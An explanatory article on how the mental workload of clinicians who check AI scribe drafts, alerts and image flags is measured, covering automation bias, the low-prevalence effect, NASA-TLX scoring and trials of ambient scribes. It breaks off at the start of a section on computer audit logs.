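# The mental workload of clinicians who review AI outputs: how it is measured and what it means for design, staffing and oversight

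## What checking an AI output involves and why it takes effort

Hospitals and clinics now use artificial intelligence (AI) to write notes and letters, mark suspicious areas on scans, warn of patients who may be getting worse and propose diagnoses. A clinician usually has to review the result before it affects anyone's care. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes this as a shift from making decisions to reviewing a machine's output. According to American Medical Association figures cited in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Bang, 2026), the share of physicians using AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% a year later.

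Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents relevant to software for writing up consultations. Guidance written specifically for these tools makes the clinician's check the central safeguard but does not specify how much time and support the check needs.

Research on mental workload tries to establish how demanding it is for clinicians to check an AI output. Feeling less burdened, finishing sooner and catching more errors are separate outcomes, so measuring one provides little evidence about the other two. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through hard eye cases with and without a conversational AI. It reports that the clinicians felt more confident and less burdened with the AI, even in cases where a correct answer turned into a wrong one.

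### One session at the workstation

A hypothetical doctor in a small rural hospital sees outpatients and also reads plain X-rays when no radiologist is in. At noon, an ambient scribe (software that records consultations and drafts clinical notes) has the note from the last visit ready to sign. Six patients have written in, and each message has a draft reply that the doctor can use, edit or discard. While the doctor prescribes an antibiotic for someone on a blood thinner, an alert warns about the combination and suggests a different drug. An image-reading program has also moved a chest X-ray to the top of the queue as possibly abnormal.

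Each of these outputs has to be checked against different evidence. For the note, most of that evidence is the doctor's memory of a conversation that ended ten minutes ago. For the replies, it is the patients' records; for the alert, a drug reference and the latest clotting test; and for the X-ray, the image itself and last year's image, if there is one.

Drafted text, such as the note and the replies, goes into the record or to the patient under the clinician's name. A flag or alert marks something as needing attention. A recommendation proposes an action or a conclusion, such as a drug, a dose or a diagnosis. One pop-up can hold both an alert and a recommendation, as the antibiotic warning does. AHRQ lists accepting, rejecting and revising as the possible responses, but clinicians can also ignore an output, which matters a great deal with alerts.

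| Output | Accept | Modify | Reject | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted text | Confirm each statement and think of what is missing | Find the faulty passage, fix it, reread what surrounds it | Write the text from scratch | Easy with a draft reply; a note still needs a signature |
| Flag or alert | Confirm the finding, then act on it | Change its location or urgency | Become satisfied that nothing is there | Costs a glance |
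| Recommendation | Check that it fits this patient and that nothing fits better | Keep the plan, change the dose or the timing | Have an alternative and a reason for it | Carry on with the existing plan |

A clinician who accepts a draft after checking it carefully makes the same click as one who accepts it unread. Ignoring an alert has the same effect on the patient as rejecting it, but takes almost no effort.

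Rejecting an AI flag can take a lot of effort because the clinician has to be convinced that nothing is there. In *Cognitive Load*, the neuroradiologist Satyam Ghodasara describes a brain study that a program had flagged for a blocked large artery without showing where. Ghodasara searched for five extra minutes, found nothing, and moved on without knowing whether the program had raised a false alarm or the radiologist had missed a blockage. The vendor's software could locate the suspected blockage, but regulatory constraints prevented it from displaying the location.

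### The parts of the cost

To review an AI output, a clinician has to read it (r), find evidence to check it against (f), compare the two (c), correct any errors (k) and return to whatever the output interrupted (b). This effort has to be weighed against the work the AI saves the clinician (w).

$$\text{net cost} = r + f + c + k + b - w$$

In a hypothetical example, a doctor takes 180 seconds to write a reply unaided, including a look at the chart. With an AI draft, the doctor spends 25 seconds reading, 60 in the chart, 15 comparing the two, 15 correcting the draft and 10 picking up the earlier task. The total is 125 seconds, a saving of 55. If the draft also mentions an old test result that the doctor would not have brought up, and tracking it down takes another minute, the total rises to 185 seconds, 5 more than without the draft. If the doctor instead skips the chart and the comparison,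 the total falls to 50 seconds, a saving of 130. Because skipping the checks saves the most time, a time saving alone cannot show that checking has become easier.

In some specialties, finding and comparing can cancel out the whole benefit of the AI. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* (2022) gives the example of pathology, where a single digitised slide can contain billions of pixels. A program sensitive enough to catch one rare finding on such a slide may also produce many false marks, and the pathologist has to check them all.

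Returning to an interrupted task takes effort, which is easy to overlook because it affects other work. AHRQ's review of cognitive load in diagnosis describes some small studies of this problem. Eighteen emergency department staff resumed only 87% of their interrupted clinical tasks. In a simulation, ten intensive care nurses temporarily or permanently forgot 5.5% of their interrupted tasks. Radiology residents were 12% more likely to make a diagnostic error when they took one more phone call than usual. None of these interruptions came from an AI, and an alert about the patient on the screen is presumably less disruptive than a call about someone else. Still, the clinician has to read the alert to find out whether it concerns that patient.

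### Why omissions are harder to find than false statements

Suppose a patient mentions as she is leaving that she has stopped taking her blood-pressure tablets. If the AI scribe's draft says she takes them daily, the doctor can check that sentence against memory. If the draft leaves the tablets out, nothing in it prompts the doctor to check, so the doctor has to recall unaided what else came up in the visit and compare that with the draft.

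A reviewer checking for false statements can stop at the last line of the draft, but a search for omissions has no set end point. A thorough search nearly repeats the original work, because the reviewer has to go back over the visit, reread the record or search the whole image. The AI was supposed to save the clinician this work (w in the sum above), so a reviewer who looks hard for omissions loses much of the saving.

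Clinicians may also remember less when they most need to. People retain information better when they have produced it than when they have only read it, which psychologists call the generation effect. AHRQ therefore infers that clinicians who rely on scribes may recall patient details less well than if they had written the notes. The inference is plausible, but it rests on laboratory work rather than studies of scribes.

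Researchers say a reviewer makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error when they act on a wrong suggestion because the system made it. Both can result from automation bias, which means following an automated suggestion instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. A related idea, complacency, means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants.

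### Mental workload, and what it is not

Mental workload, which many authors call cognitive load, is the share of a person's limited attention and effort that a task takes up. Much of the limit comes from working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. When irrelevant demands fill that store, clinicians rely on fast, intuitive judgement and have trouble switching to slow analysis, according to AHRQ. The agency adds that little research has established a causal link between high load and worse diagnosis. Part of the reason is that researchers cannot observe load directly. They infer it from bodily signs, such as variation in heart rate, or from questionnaires, such as the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate six aspects of workload after doing a task.

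Mental workload depends on the kind of work as well as the time it takes. Five minutes of searching for a blockage that may not exist can tire a radiologist more than five minutes of routine reporting. Ghodasara, a radiologist, describes being less tired at the end of the day when using programs that draft the "impression", the summary at the end of a radiology report, even though they may save little time.

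Stress is a strained reaction to demand or threat. It can be high even when there is little to do, such as when a person watches a machine that rarely fails but will be blamed if it does. Burnout is a lasting state of exhaustion and detachment that builds up over months and has many causes besides software. Bang cites figures showing that its prevalence among clinicians peaked at 62.8% in 2021 and had fallen to about 45% by 2023. A before-and-after study during that decline would probably have found less burnout whether or not AI was introduced.

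Verification burden, a narrower concept than workload, is the time and effort a clinician spends checking an AI output against the patient, the record or the image, and correcting it. Bang distinguishes it from "extraneous load", a term from cognitive load theory, which psychologists developed to explain learning. In that theory, intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material, and extraneous load comes from irrelevant or badly arranged information around it. Bang argues that verification burden is part of the job of supervising an AI and would remain even if the display were perfect.

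Reading Ghodasara's scan involved both kinds of effort. Searching for the location was extraneous because the software could have supplied it. Deciding whether the artery was blocked would have been necessary however the screen was designed. That decision could arguably be called the intrinsic load of a new task, with no need for a separate name, but either way a designer can remove only the search.

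None of the 21 studies in Bang's review measured verification burden, automation bias or complacency with a validated instrument. Clinical researchers have borrowed their explanations of how these work from older studies of people and machines.

### Watching for faults that rarely come

Much of that older work concerns industrial plants and cockpits. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process operators. She observed that engineers automate a plant because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to do whatever they could not automate and to monitor the automation. But people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but somebody must then notice when the alarm has failed, and operators do not closely watch a system that has run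 acceptably for a long time. Requiring a written log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, just as a clinician can sign a drafted note without taking in what it says.

Checking is harder when the computer is better at the task than the operator supervising it. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot retrace its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She proposed that the computer make decisions using methods and a pace that the operator can follow, even where this is technically less efficient.

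*Ironies of Automation* is mainly an argument, and the findings it cites are mixed. In one study, operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. In another, people did better by hand when they had only one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. These findings suggest the testable prediction that AI drafts will tend to save clinicians effort on long, complicated notes but add effort on two-line replies.

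Experiments on visual search, where people look for a target among distracting items, have found an effect similar to the one Bainbridge claimed for rare faults. In a study by Wolfe and colleagues, observers missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one and 30% when one trial in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Later experiments found the same effect with mammograms and pictures of skin lesions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that trained radiologists are susceptible too.

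Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. They used signal detection theory, which splits performance into sensitivity (d′), how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and criterion (c), how much evidence the person demands before answering "present". With H as the share of targets that the observer catches, F as the share of target-free trials on which the observer raises a false alarm, and z as the conversion of a proportion into standard normal units:

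$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Rarity moved the criterion a long way towards "absent" (standardised difference 1.80, 95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), but sensitivity showed no reliable change (0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). A hypothetical observer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.5 and no bias towards either answer misses about 11% of targets and raises false alarms on 11% of the other trials. If only the criterion moves, by 0.7 towards "absent", misses rise to 29% and false alarms fall below 3%, even though the observer can still distinguish targets as well as before.

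The effect may be smaller in clinics. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which is a common sign that weaker results went unpublished. The shift was also larger when observers learned after every trial whether they had been right, and Caruso and colleagues note that many real search jobs offer little or no immediate feedback. Professional expertise made no clear difference. The mechanism is also in some dispute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 members of the public and attributed most misses to drifting attention, which would call for different remedies than a cautious criterion would.

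Looking for a known target in a picture also differs from looking for an unknown mistake in a paragraph. But suppose Wolfe's figures did carry over to drafts. Out of a thousand drafts from a poor system that gets half of them wrong, reviewers would miss 35 errors and catch 465. Out of a thousand from a good system that gets ten wrong, they would miss three and catch seven. Patients would be much safer with the good system, even though its reviewers would miss a larger share of the errors. But those reviewers would still have to check a thousand drafts to make seven corrections. On these figures, clinicians would catch a smaller share of AI errors as those errors became rarer, and each catch would take far more effort.

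### Losing track of the case

An operator who takes over from a machine needs to know the current state of the process, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks that feel and must act on minimal information if something goes wrong.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to give advice. The system then failed. People with low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was happening and what would follow from it, took longer to decide once they were on their own. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris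 thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people who are given an answer do not work through the material as they would to produce one.

The harm measured in this experiment was slower decisions after an obvious failure. A subtly wrong draft gives the clinician no such signal, so extending the result to missed errors is an inference. If it holds, clinicians who form their own view first should notice more AI errors than those who see the output first. The theory also predicts more trouble with draft replies than with scribe notes, because a doctor has taken an active part in the consultation behind the note but may first read the patient's question and the proposed answer within the same few seconds.

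### Where the attention goes, and how hard the check is

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and explained both largely through attention. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and their manual tasks competed with the automated one. On this view, complacency is a way of dividing limited attention rather than a character flaw. A doctor who closely checks a usually correct draft has less attention for the X-ray, so it makes sense to check the draft somewhat less closely, but a doctor can also check it too little. Experts showed complacency as well as beginners, and simple practice did not cure it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either.

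This implies that clinicians will check less when the waiting room is full, whatever the policy on careful review. AHRQ also associates automation bias with time pressure and high workload. But Bainbridge quotes a 1972 paper by Sinaiko in which people left most of the work to the computer when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Perhaps busy people rely on whichever they trust more, themselves or the machine. If so, clinicians in a crowded clinic could hastily accept one tool's output and dismiss another's.

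Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, screened 890 papers and kept 40 in which automation had led people into errors that they were able to check for. They found automation bias in single tasks as well as in multitasking, so competition between tasks cannot fully explain it, as many human-factors researchers had held. The single tasks were typically diagnosis rather than monitoring, and typically had high verification complexity, meaning that the output was hard to check. A clinician can verify a drug dose by looking up one number, but verifying a proposed diagnosis may take the history, the examination, several tests and a view on what else could explain them. This suggests that reviewers will miss wrong diagnoses more often than wrong doses, even when they have nothing else to do.

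The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Only six of the 40 studies came from health care, and few of the 40 reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) described a later experiment that went against it, in which neither task complexity nor interruptions affected how often participants made omission or commission errors with prescribing alerts. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019), fewer participants opened the relevant drug references when the decision support was wrong than when they had no support, and a smaller share of time spent viewing those references was associated with more omission and commission errors. Checking less also takes less effort, so a low workload rating can come from a clinician who found the output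 easy to verify or from one who barely verified it.

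## Questionnaires: how much effort clinicians say they spend

Most studies of AI and clinicians' mental workload ask clinicians how much effort they spent, usually with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that a NASA research group created for aviation. Bang found the NASA-TLX, or a version derived from it, in 16 of 21 studies of clinical AI. Its scores are judgements from memory rather than measurements taken while people work.

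### From six ratings to one score

On the paper version, people rate each of the six aspects by marking an unnumbered line with 20 steps. Researchers convert the marks into scores, often from 0 to 100. The table shows how a hypothetical doctor might rate two mornings in clinic, one spent typing notes and one spent checking AI drafts.

| Scale | What the person rates | Typing notes | Checking drafts | Weight |
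|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and looking the task took | 70 | 90 | 5 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure there was | 60 | 30 | 4 |
| Performance | How well it went, from perfect (0) to failure (100) | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Effort | How hard the person had to work to do that well | 65 | 65 | 3 |
| Frustration | How insecure, irritated or stressed the person felt | 35 | 45 | 2 |

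Higher numbers mean more workload on every scale, so on the performance scale a lower number means better performance. The doctor's 40 means the morning went fairly well. Someone who misreads the scale and marks 60 to express the same satisfaction gets a higher workload score, even though the morning was no harder.

The raw score is the plain average of the six ratings. For the typing morning:

$$\text{raw} = \frac{70+10+60+40+65+35}{6} = 46.7$$

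For the weighted score, the person also looks at each of the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the scale that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it.

$$\text{weighted} = \frac{5(70)+0(10)+4(60)+1(40)+3(65)+2(35)}{15} = 59.7$$

*Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* (Said, Gozdzik and colleagues, 2020) reports that the two scores correlate highly and that the raw one is quicker to collect. A high correlation means that both methods rank tasks in much the same order, but the scores are not interchangeable, as the 13-point gap here shows. Much of the gap comes from physical demand, which makes up a sixth of the raw score and none of the weighted one.

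On the morning with AI drafts, the doctor's time pressure is 30 points lower, but mental demand is 20 points higher and frustration 10 points higher. The raw score is still 46.7 and, with the same weights, the weighted score is still 59.7. A study that reported only totals would find that the AI had made no difference, even though the doctor was less rushed, thinking harder and more irritated. Such a pattern is plausible when software writes quickly and a person has to check the result. Bang recommends that future studies report the scales separately.

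The performance scale causes another problem for research on checking. Clinicians rate how well they think they did, so errors they miss keep their workload scores down. Suppose one of the drafts left out a drug allergy and the doctor signed it without noticing. The doctor would still mark 40, whereas a doctor who knew about the mistake might mark 90, which would raise the raw score from 46.7 to 55.

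### Shorter versions, and what a score means

Many studies of ambient scribes use only three of the scales: mental demand, temporal demand and effort. The hypothetical doctor's average on those three falls from 65 when typing to 61.7 when checking. The changes cancelled out on the full questionnaire, but the short version makes checking look slightly better because it omits frustration, which got worse.

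The Physician Task Load adds up the scores for four items (mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand and effort) instead of averaging them, so its total runs from 0 to 400. The doctor's total would fall from 205 to 195. Reading that 10-point drop as a change out of 100 would overstate it fourfold.

Workload has no gold standard, so researchers validate the questionnaire by testing whether scores rise when a task should be harder. Said and colleagues pooled 1,160 questionnaires that 128 anaesthesia and intensive care staff had filled in after computer-based monitoring tasks. Scores were lower when people answered correctly or felt confident in their answer, and higher when the researchers distracted them with simple sums. *Assessment of Healthcare Provider Workload in Neonatal Resuscitation* (Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer, 2020) is based on 204 questionnaires from staff who had attended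 births. The median score was 55 when the baby needed a breathing tube and 30 when it did not.

These results support using the questionnaire for a short, well-defined task that people rate straight afterwards. In some of the monitoring tasks, participants saw a screen for as little as three seconds. Studies of AI often apply the questionnaire much more broadly. In *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, Mircea, McFadyen and colleagues (2026) asked 131 mental health clinicians to think back over 30 days and rate assessments for which an AI tool had gathered information in advance, then assessments without it. The clinicians reported lower load with the tool. Limbic, which makes the tool, is listed among the authors' affiliations. The paper cites correlations of 0.33 to 0.49 between the NASA-TLX and other workload measures, so the measures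 share only 11% to 24% of their variation (the correlations squared).

Published norms give a rough idea of what counts as a high score. Zehnder and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Grier that found a mean of 45 across all tasks and a median of 50.6 for medical tasks, with the middle half of medical scores between about 39 and 61. But Grier combined raw and weighted scores, which can differ for the same task. The hypothetical doctor's morning of typing scores below the medical median by the raw method and near the top of the middle half by the weighted one.

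### Trials of ambient scribes

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomised comparison of scribes with ordinary note-writing. The two-month trial assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. Compared with usual note-writing, Physician Task Load fell by 39.9 points with DAX (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 71.9) and by 31.7 points with Nabla, though Nabla's interval ran from a fall of 63.8 to a rise of 0.4. On a 100-point scale, these falls are about 10 and 8 points.

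The main outcome, the time physicians spent in their notes, fell by 9.5% with Nabla and showed no reliable change with DAX (a fall of 1.7%, with an interval from a 9.4% fall to a 5.9% rise). So the physicians with DAX reported a lower workload without demonstrably saving time on notes. Perhaps checking a draft is less tiring per minute than writing, much as Ghodasara found with drafted radiology impressions. Or the physicians may have liked having the software and rated their workload lower for that reason.

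Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which probably reduced the measured effect. If relief were proportional to use, the 10-point fall with DAX would correspond to about 30 points for a physician who used it in every visit. Proportionality is a large assumption, because physicians presumably picked the visits where they expected the scribe to help most.

Afshar and colleagues ran a smaller trial of a scribe called Abridge with 66 clinicians in Wisconsin. All the clinicians eventually got the scribe, in three randomly assigned waves, and those still waiting served as the comparison group (a stepped-wedge design). Two of the investigators, Afshar and Baumann (2026), report in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that clinicians used it for a median of 71% of notes and completed 99.7% of the surveys. The share of clinicians with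 high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. Bang reports that the scribe lowered the trial's burnout score, which combines exhaustion with detachment from other people, by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (interval 0.25 to 0.62). Professional fulfilment, the other main outcome, did not rise significantly, according to the medical news site Consultant360's summary of the published paper.

Almost everyone in the Wisconsin trial answered the surveys, so missing answers cannot explain the result. But the trial enrolled only clinicians who were willing to use the technology, and everyone knew when they had it. Exhaustion and detachment are also less directly related to the work of checking than task load is, and task load was only one of the trial's ten secondary outcomes.

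In *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load*, Hudson, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) ran a crossover study of 40 clinicians. Each clinician chose two similar clinic sessions, used Abridge in one and their normal method in the other, in random order, and answered three NASA-TLX items after each. The summed score was 221.2 out of 300 with the normal method and 118.2 with Abridge. Rating each session as it ended is a strength, because the clinicians did not have to remember how they had felt weeks earlier. However, the study used a convenience sample with only one session per method, and one author was Abridge's chief clinical officer.

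The biggest fall in reported workload outside small simulations comes from the weakest survey. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) studied the introduction of the AI scribe Abridge in 14 emergency departments. Scores on the same three items fell from 72.1 to 31.9 out of 100. Of the 329 clinicians who received the survey, 25 answered before the introduction and 15 afterwards, and they were mostly different people. All 15 used the scribe, and clinicians who had tried it and disliked it may not have replied. Kashiouris and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than definitive, but the evidence may be too weak even for that.

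The table puts the scores on a common scale to show how far they differ. It also includes Olson's before-and-after study, which is in Bang's review. *Large Language Models in Surgery* gives its scale as ten points.

| Study | Comparison | Clinicians | Reported fall | Fall out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukac, Nabla | Randomised, against usual notes | 238 across three groups | 31.7 of 400 | 8 |
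| Lukac, DAX | Randomised, against usual notes | 238 across three groups | 39.9 of 400 | 10 |
| Olson | Before and after, no control group | 263 | 2.64 of 10 | 26 |
| Hudson | Both methods in random order | 40 | 103 of 300 | 34 |
| Kashiouris | Before and after, mostly different people | 25, then 15 | 40.2 of 100 | 40 |

The only trial with a separate randomised control group found by far the smallest effects. This must be partly because its clinicians made little use of the scribes and its questionnaire included an item on physical demand, which software can hardly change. But uncontrolled studies also tend to exaggerate benefits, and the available data don't show how much each factor contributed.

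A newer trial offers some evidence that the ratings reflect more than general enthusiasm for AI. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had clinicians try two scribes in a randomised crossover. Both products reduced burnout, but clinicians were more satisfied with one, which also saved more time. If they had only liked the idea of a scribe, they would have had less reason to prefer one.

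The time savings are small compared with the changes in how clinicians feel. Afshar and Baumann put the saving in Wisconsin at 0.34 hours of note-writing per eight-hour day, or about 20 minutes, after removing extreme values. An apparent reduction in work outside hours was no longer significant when they excluded the top 3% of observations. Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with others at the same five US institutions. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, about 3% of the day. Rebecca Mishuris, one of the study's authors, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that such savings are unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout.

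### What the 2026 review can and cannot add

Bang's systematic review, published in August 2026, is the most thorough attempt to combine this evidence. It covers 21 studies with 2,885 health professionals in seven countries. Thirteen tested ambient scribes, three tested decision support and three tested image-reading AI. The other two tested draft replies to patients and an app for nurses with burnout. Results for decision support and imaging were mixed, and some clinicians reported more work with the AI. Bang considered those studies too different to pool.

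All six pooled results are therefore labelled as ambient scribe results. In the table below, "SD" means standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers combine results from questionnaires with different scales.

| Outcome | Studies | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2 | 1.29 SD lower | 3.64 lower to 1.07 higher |
| Temporal demand | 2 | 1.46 SD lower | 2.81 lower to 0.11 lower |
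| Effort | 2 | 1.29 SD lower | 2.16 lower to 0.42 lower |
| Work exhaustion | 3 | 0.35 points lower | 0.58 lower to 0.12 lower |
| Odds of burnout | 3 | 0.47 times | 0.25 to 0.86 times |
| Documentation time | 2 | 0.24 SD lower | 1.10 lower to 0.61 higher |

The intervals are wide mainly because there are few studies. Bang used a cautious method that, with only two studies, multiplies the standard error by 12.71 instead of the usual 1.96. The usual method would have given an interval for mental demand of 1.65 to 0.93 lower. Two studies give little information about the effect in other settings, so the result for mental demand is not evidence that scribes fail to reduce it.

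For the two outcomes with three studies, Bang also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate where the true effect would lie in a new setting. The interval for burnout runs from 0.06 to 3.82 times the odds. This range includes both a near-disappearance of burnout and an almost fourfold increase in its odds, so it gives a hospital little help in deciding whether to use a scribe.

More studies of the same kind would narrow these intervals without removing the bias. The three NASA-TLX results are all based on the same two uncontrolled before-and-after studies of Abridge. One is Olson's. The other, *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians*, took place at Sutter Health, which Bang notes is an investor in Abridge. Sutter specifically selected 100 clinicians, including clinical leaders and informatics champions. *Application of artificial intelligence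 tools and clinical documentation burden* reports that only 57 completed both surveys. The pooled workload figures do not include the task-load results from Lukac's randomised trial.

The review also contains several inconsistencies that matter to anyone who wants to quote it:

- It gives the fall in Hudson's crossover study as 60.7% in some places and 46.6% in another. The drop from 221.2 to 118.2 is 46.6% of the starting score. Hudson and colleagues reported 60.7%, a figure that results from dividing the drop by the average of the two scores.
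- It says that scribes consistently cut NASA-TLX scores by 24 to 40 points. The upper figure matches Lukac's 39.9, which is out of 400 and so equals about 10 out of 100.
- It describes the fall with Nabla as statistically significant, although the interval in the trial's own abstract includes zero.
- Its text rates the evidence that scribes reduce workload as moderately certain and sees no serious risk of bias. Its summary table marks the risk of bias as serious and gives moderate certainty only for effort, with low certainty for temporal demand and very low for mental demand.
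- One of the three studies in its work exhaustion result tested AI replies to patients' messages, not a scribe.

Bang also calls the reductions clinically meaningful because they exceed a "minimally important difference" of ten points. The review's only reference for that threshold is the one it uses for the questionnaire itself, so ten points should not be treated as an established cut-off. If it were one, the best randomised estimate, Lukac's DAX result, would fall just short, as it converts to 9.975 points. For a more concrete comparison, scores in the resuscitation study were 25 points higher for births where the baby needed a breathing tube than for those where it did not.

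Bang reviewed studies to learn whether AI reduces clinicians' mental burden or shifts it from writing to checking. The question remains open because none of the studies used a validated measure of verification burden.

### How much work the editing takes

Kashiouris and colleagues suggest that an AI scribe may shift mental work rather than remove it. Clinicians write less, but they must quickly spot inaccuracies, omissions and distortions in the draft.

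Their timing data fit this suggestion. They compared active editing time, measured from the first edit after the initial draft until the signature, for 164 clinicians who wrote some notes with the scribe and some without. The typical clinician took 19.2 minutes with an AI draft and 18.4 without one, and the median difference within clinicians was 0.17 minutes (interval −1.00 to 1.55). Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI-assisted note but took about as long to finish it.

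But this comparison leaves out the time that clinicians without the scribe spent dictating or typing their first version. A scribe could spare them that work even if revision took as long as before. Total effort would then fall, and the survey respondents would be right to feel relieved. The measure also excludes any stretch of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity. Clinicians spend some of that time away seeing patients, but they may spend some of it reading the draft closely or trying to remember what the patient said.

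O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, reviewed 57 studies of AI documentation and found that few measured the burden of editing. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Bang reports that total documentation time at Sutter Health fell from 6.2 to 5.3 minutes per appointment. If editing took as long in real clinics as in the simulations, it would account for most of those 5.3 minutes. It may well take less, because people in a simulation know that someone is watching how well they edit.

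O'Kane and colleagues cite reports that AI scribes made up content in 1.47% of note sentences and omitted content from 3.45% of transcript sentences. At the first rate, ten notes of 40 sentences each would contain about six made-up sentences for an editor to find. Raters judged 44% of the made-up sentences and 16.7% of the omissions serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. The studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current scribes may make fewer mistakes.

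O'Kane and colleagues report that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors are mostly wrong words, though, and they add that omissions may be particularly hard to identify. Several studies also found that notes were longer with a scribe, even though clinicians typed less of them, which gives clinicians more to read and verify. Some users complained about the constant proofreading.

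Clinicians were checking other people's drafts before AI scribes existed. Many emergency departments employ human scribes, whose notes a clinician has to review and sign. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study by Hess and colleagues in which a human scribe programme at two departments cut documentation time by 36%. Much of the relief that clinicians report with AI scribes may therefore come from not having to write the notes themselves. A trial comparing AI scribes with human ones could hold that benefit roughly constant and show whether AI drafts are harder to check.

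### What the ratings leave out

Clinicians in all these studies knew whether they were using AI, since there is no placebo for an AI scribe. Most participants had also volunteered or been put forward by their managers. Even Lukac's trial recruited through referrals from leaders and department-wide emails, according to the preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*. Randomisation makes the groups comparable, but volunteers who wanted a scribe can still be pleased to get one or disappointed not to. In interviews after the Wisconsin trial, nearly all of the ten clinicians said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if they lost the software. People who feel that strongly are unlikely to rate its burdens harshly on a survey that might decide whether they keep it.

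The other difficulty is that a rating usually covers a whole session or several weeks, and checking is a small part of that time. Suppose a session rating is the average of how demanding each minute was. A hypothetical doctor spends three hours with patients at a demand of 50 and one hour typing notes at 70, for an average of 55. With an AI scribe, the doctor spends the same three hours with patients and half an hour checking drafts at 85. The average is still 55, so the questionnaire would not show that the doctor has saved half an hour or that checking drafts is more demanding than typing notes was.

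A colleague who skims the same drafts in six minutes at a demand of 30 would average about 49, so by this measure the scribe has helped the careless reviewer more than the careful one. People don't average their day minute by minute, but any overall rating will still tend to look better when reviewers skip the checks.

Researchers could reduce the problem by asking clinicians to rate the review alone, right after signing each note. Kashiouris and colleagues propose measuring writing, editing, vigilance and automation bias separately. Even then, researchers would need to read a low rating alongside a measure of accuracy. The Wisconsin investigators assessed 7,966 notes, which scored an average of 4.44 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. Those averages are reassuring about the notes but are little evidence of how well clinicians checked them, since a note can be accurate simply because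 the draft was.

Surveys about errors have a similar limitation, because respondents can report only the inaccuracies they notice. Physicians in Lukac's trial said they "occasionally" came across clinically significant inaccuracies, with average answers of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale.

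## Computer logs: how long review takes

Every certified electronic health record has to keep an audit log, a time-stamped record of who viewed, edited or printed what, so that hospitals can check who has had access. Researchers also use these logs to work out how long tasks take. They can study thousands of messages cheaply without asking clinicians to fill anything in, and unlike questionnaires, the logs don't depend on clinicians' memories or their opinions of the software. But the logs record only actions on the computer, and clinicians do much of their checking between those actions.

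Computer logs are well suited to studying draft replies to patients' messages. The clinician has to click a button to begin a reply, so the time spent before and after that click can be measured separately.

### From clicks to seconds

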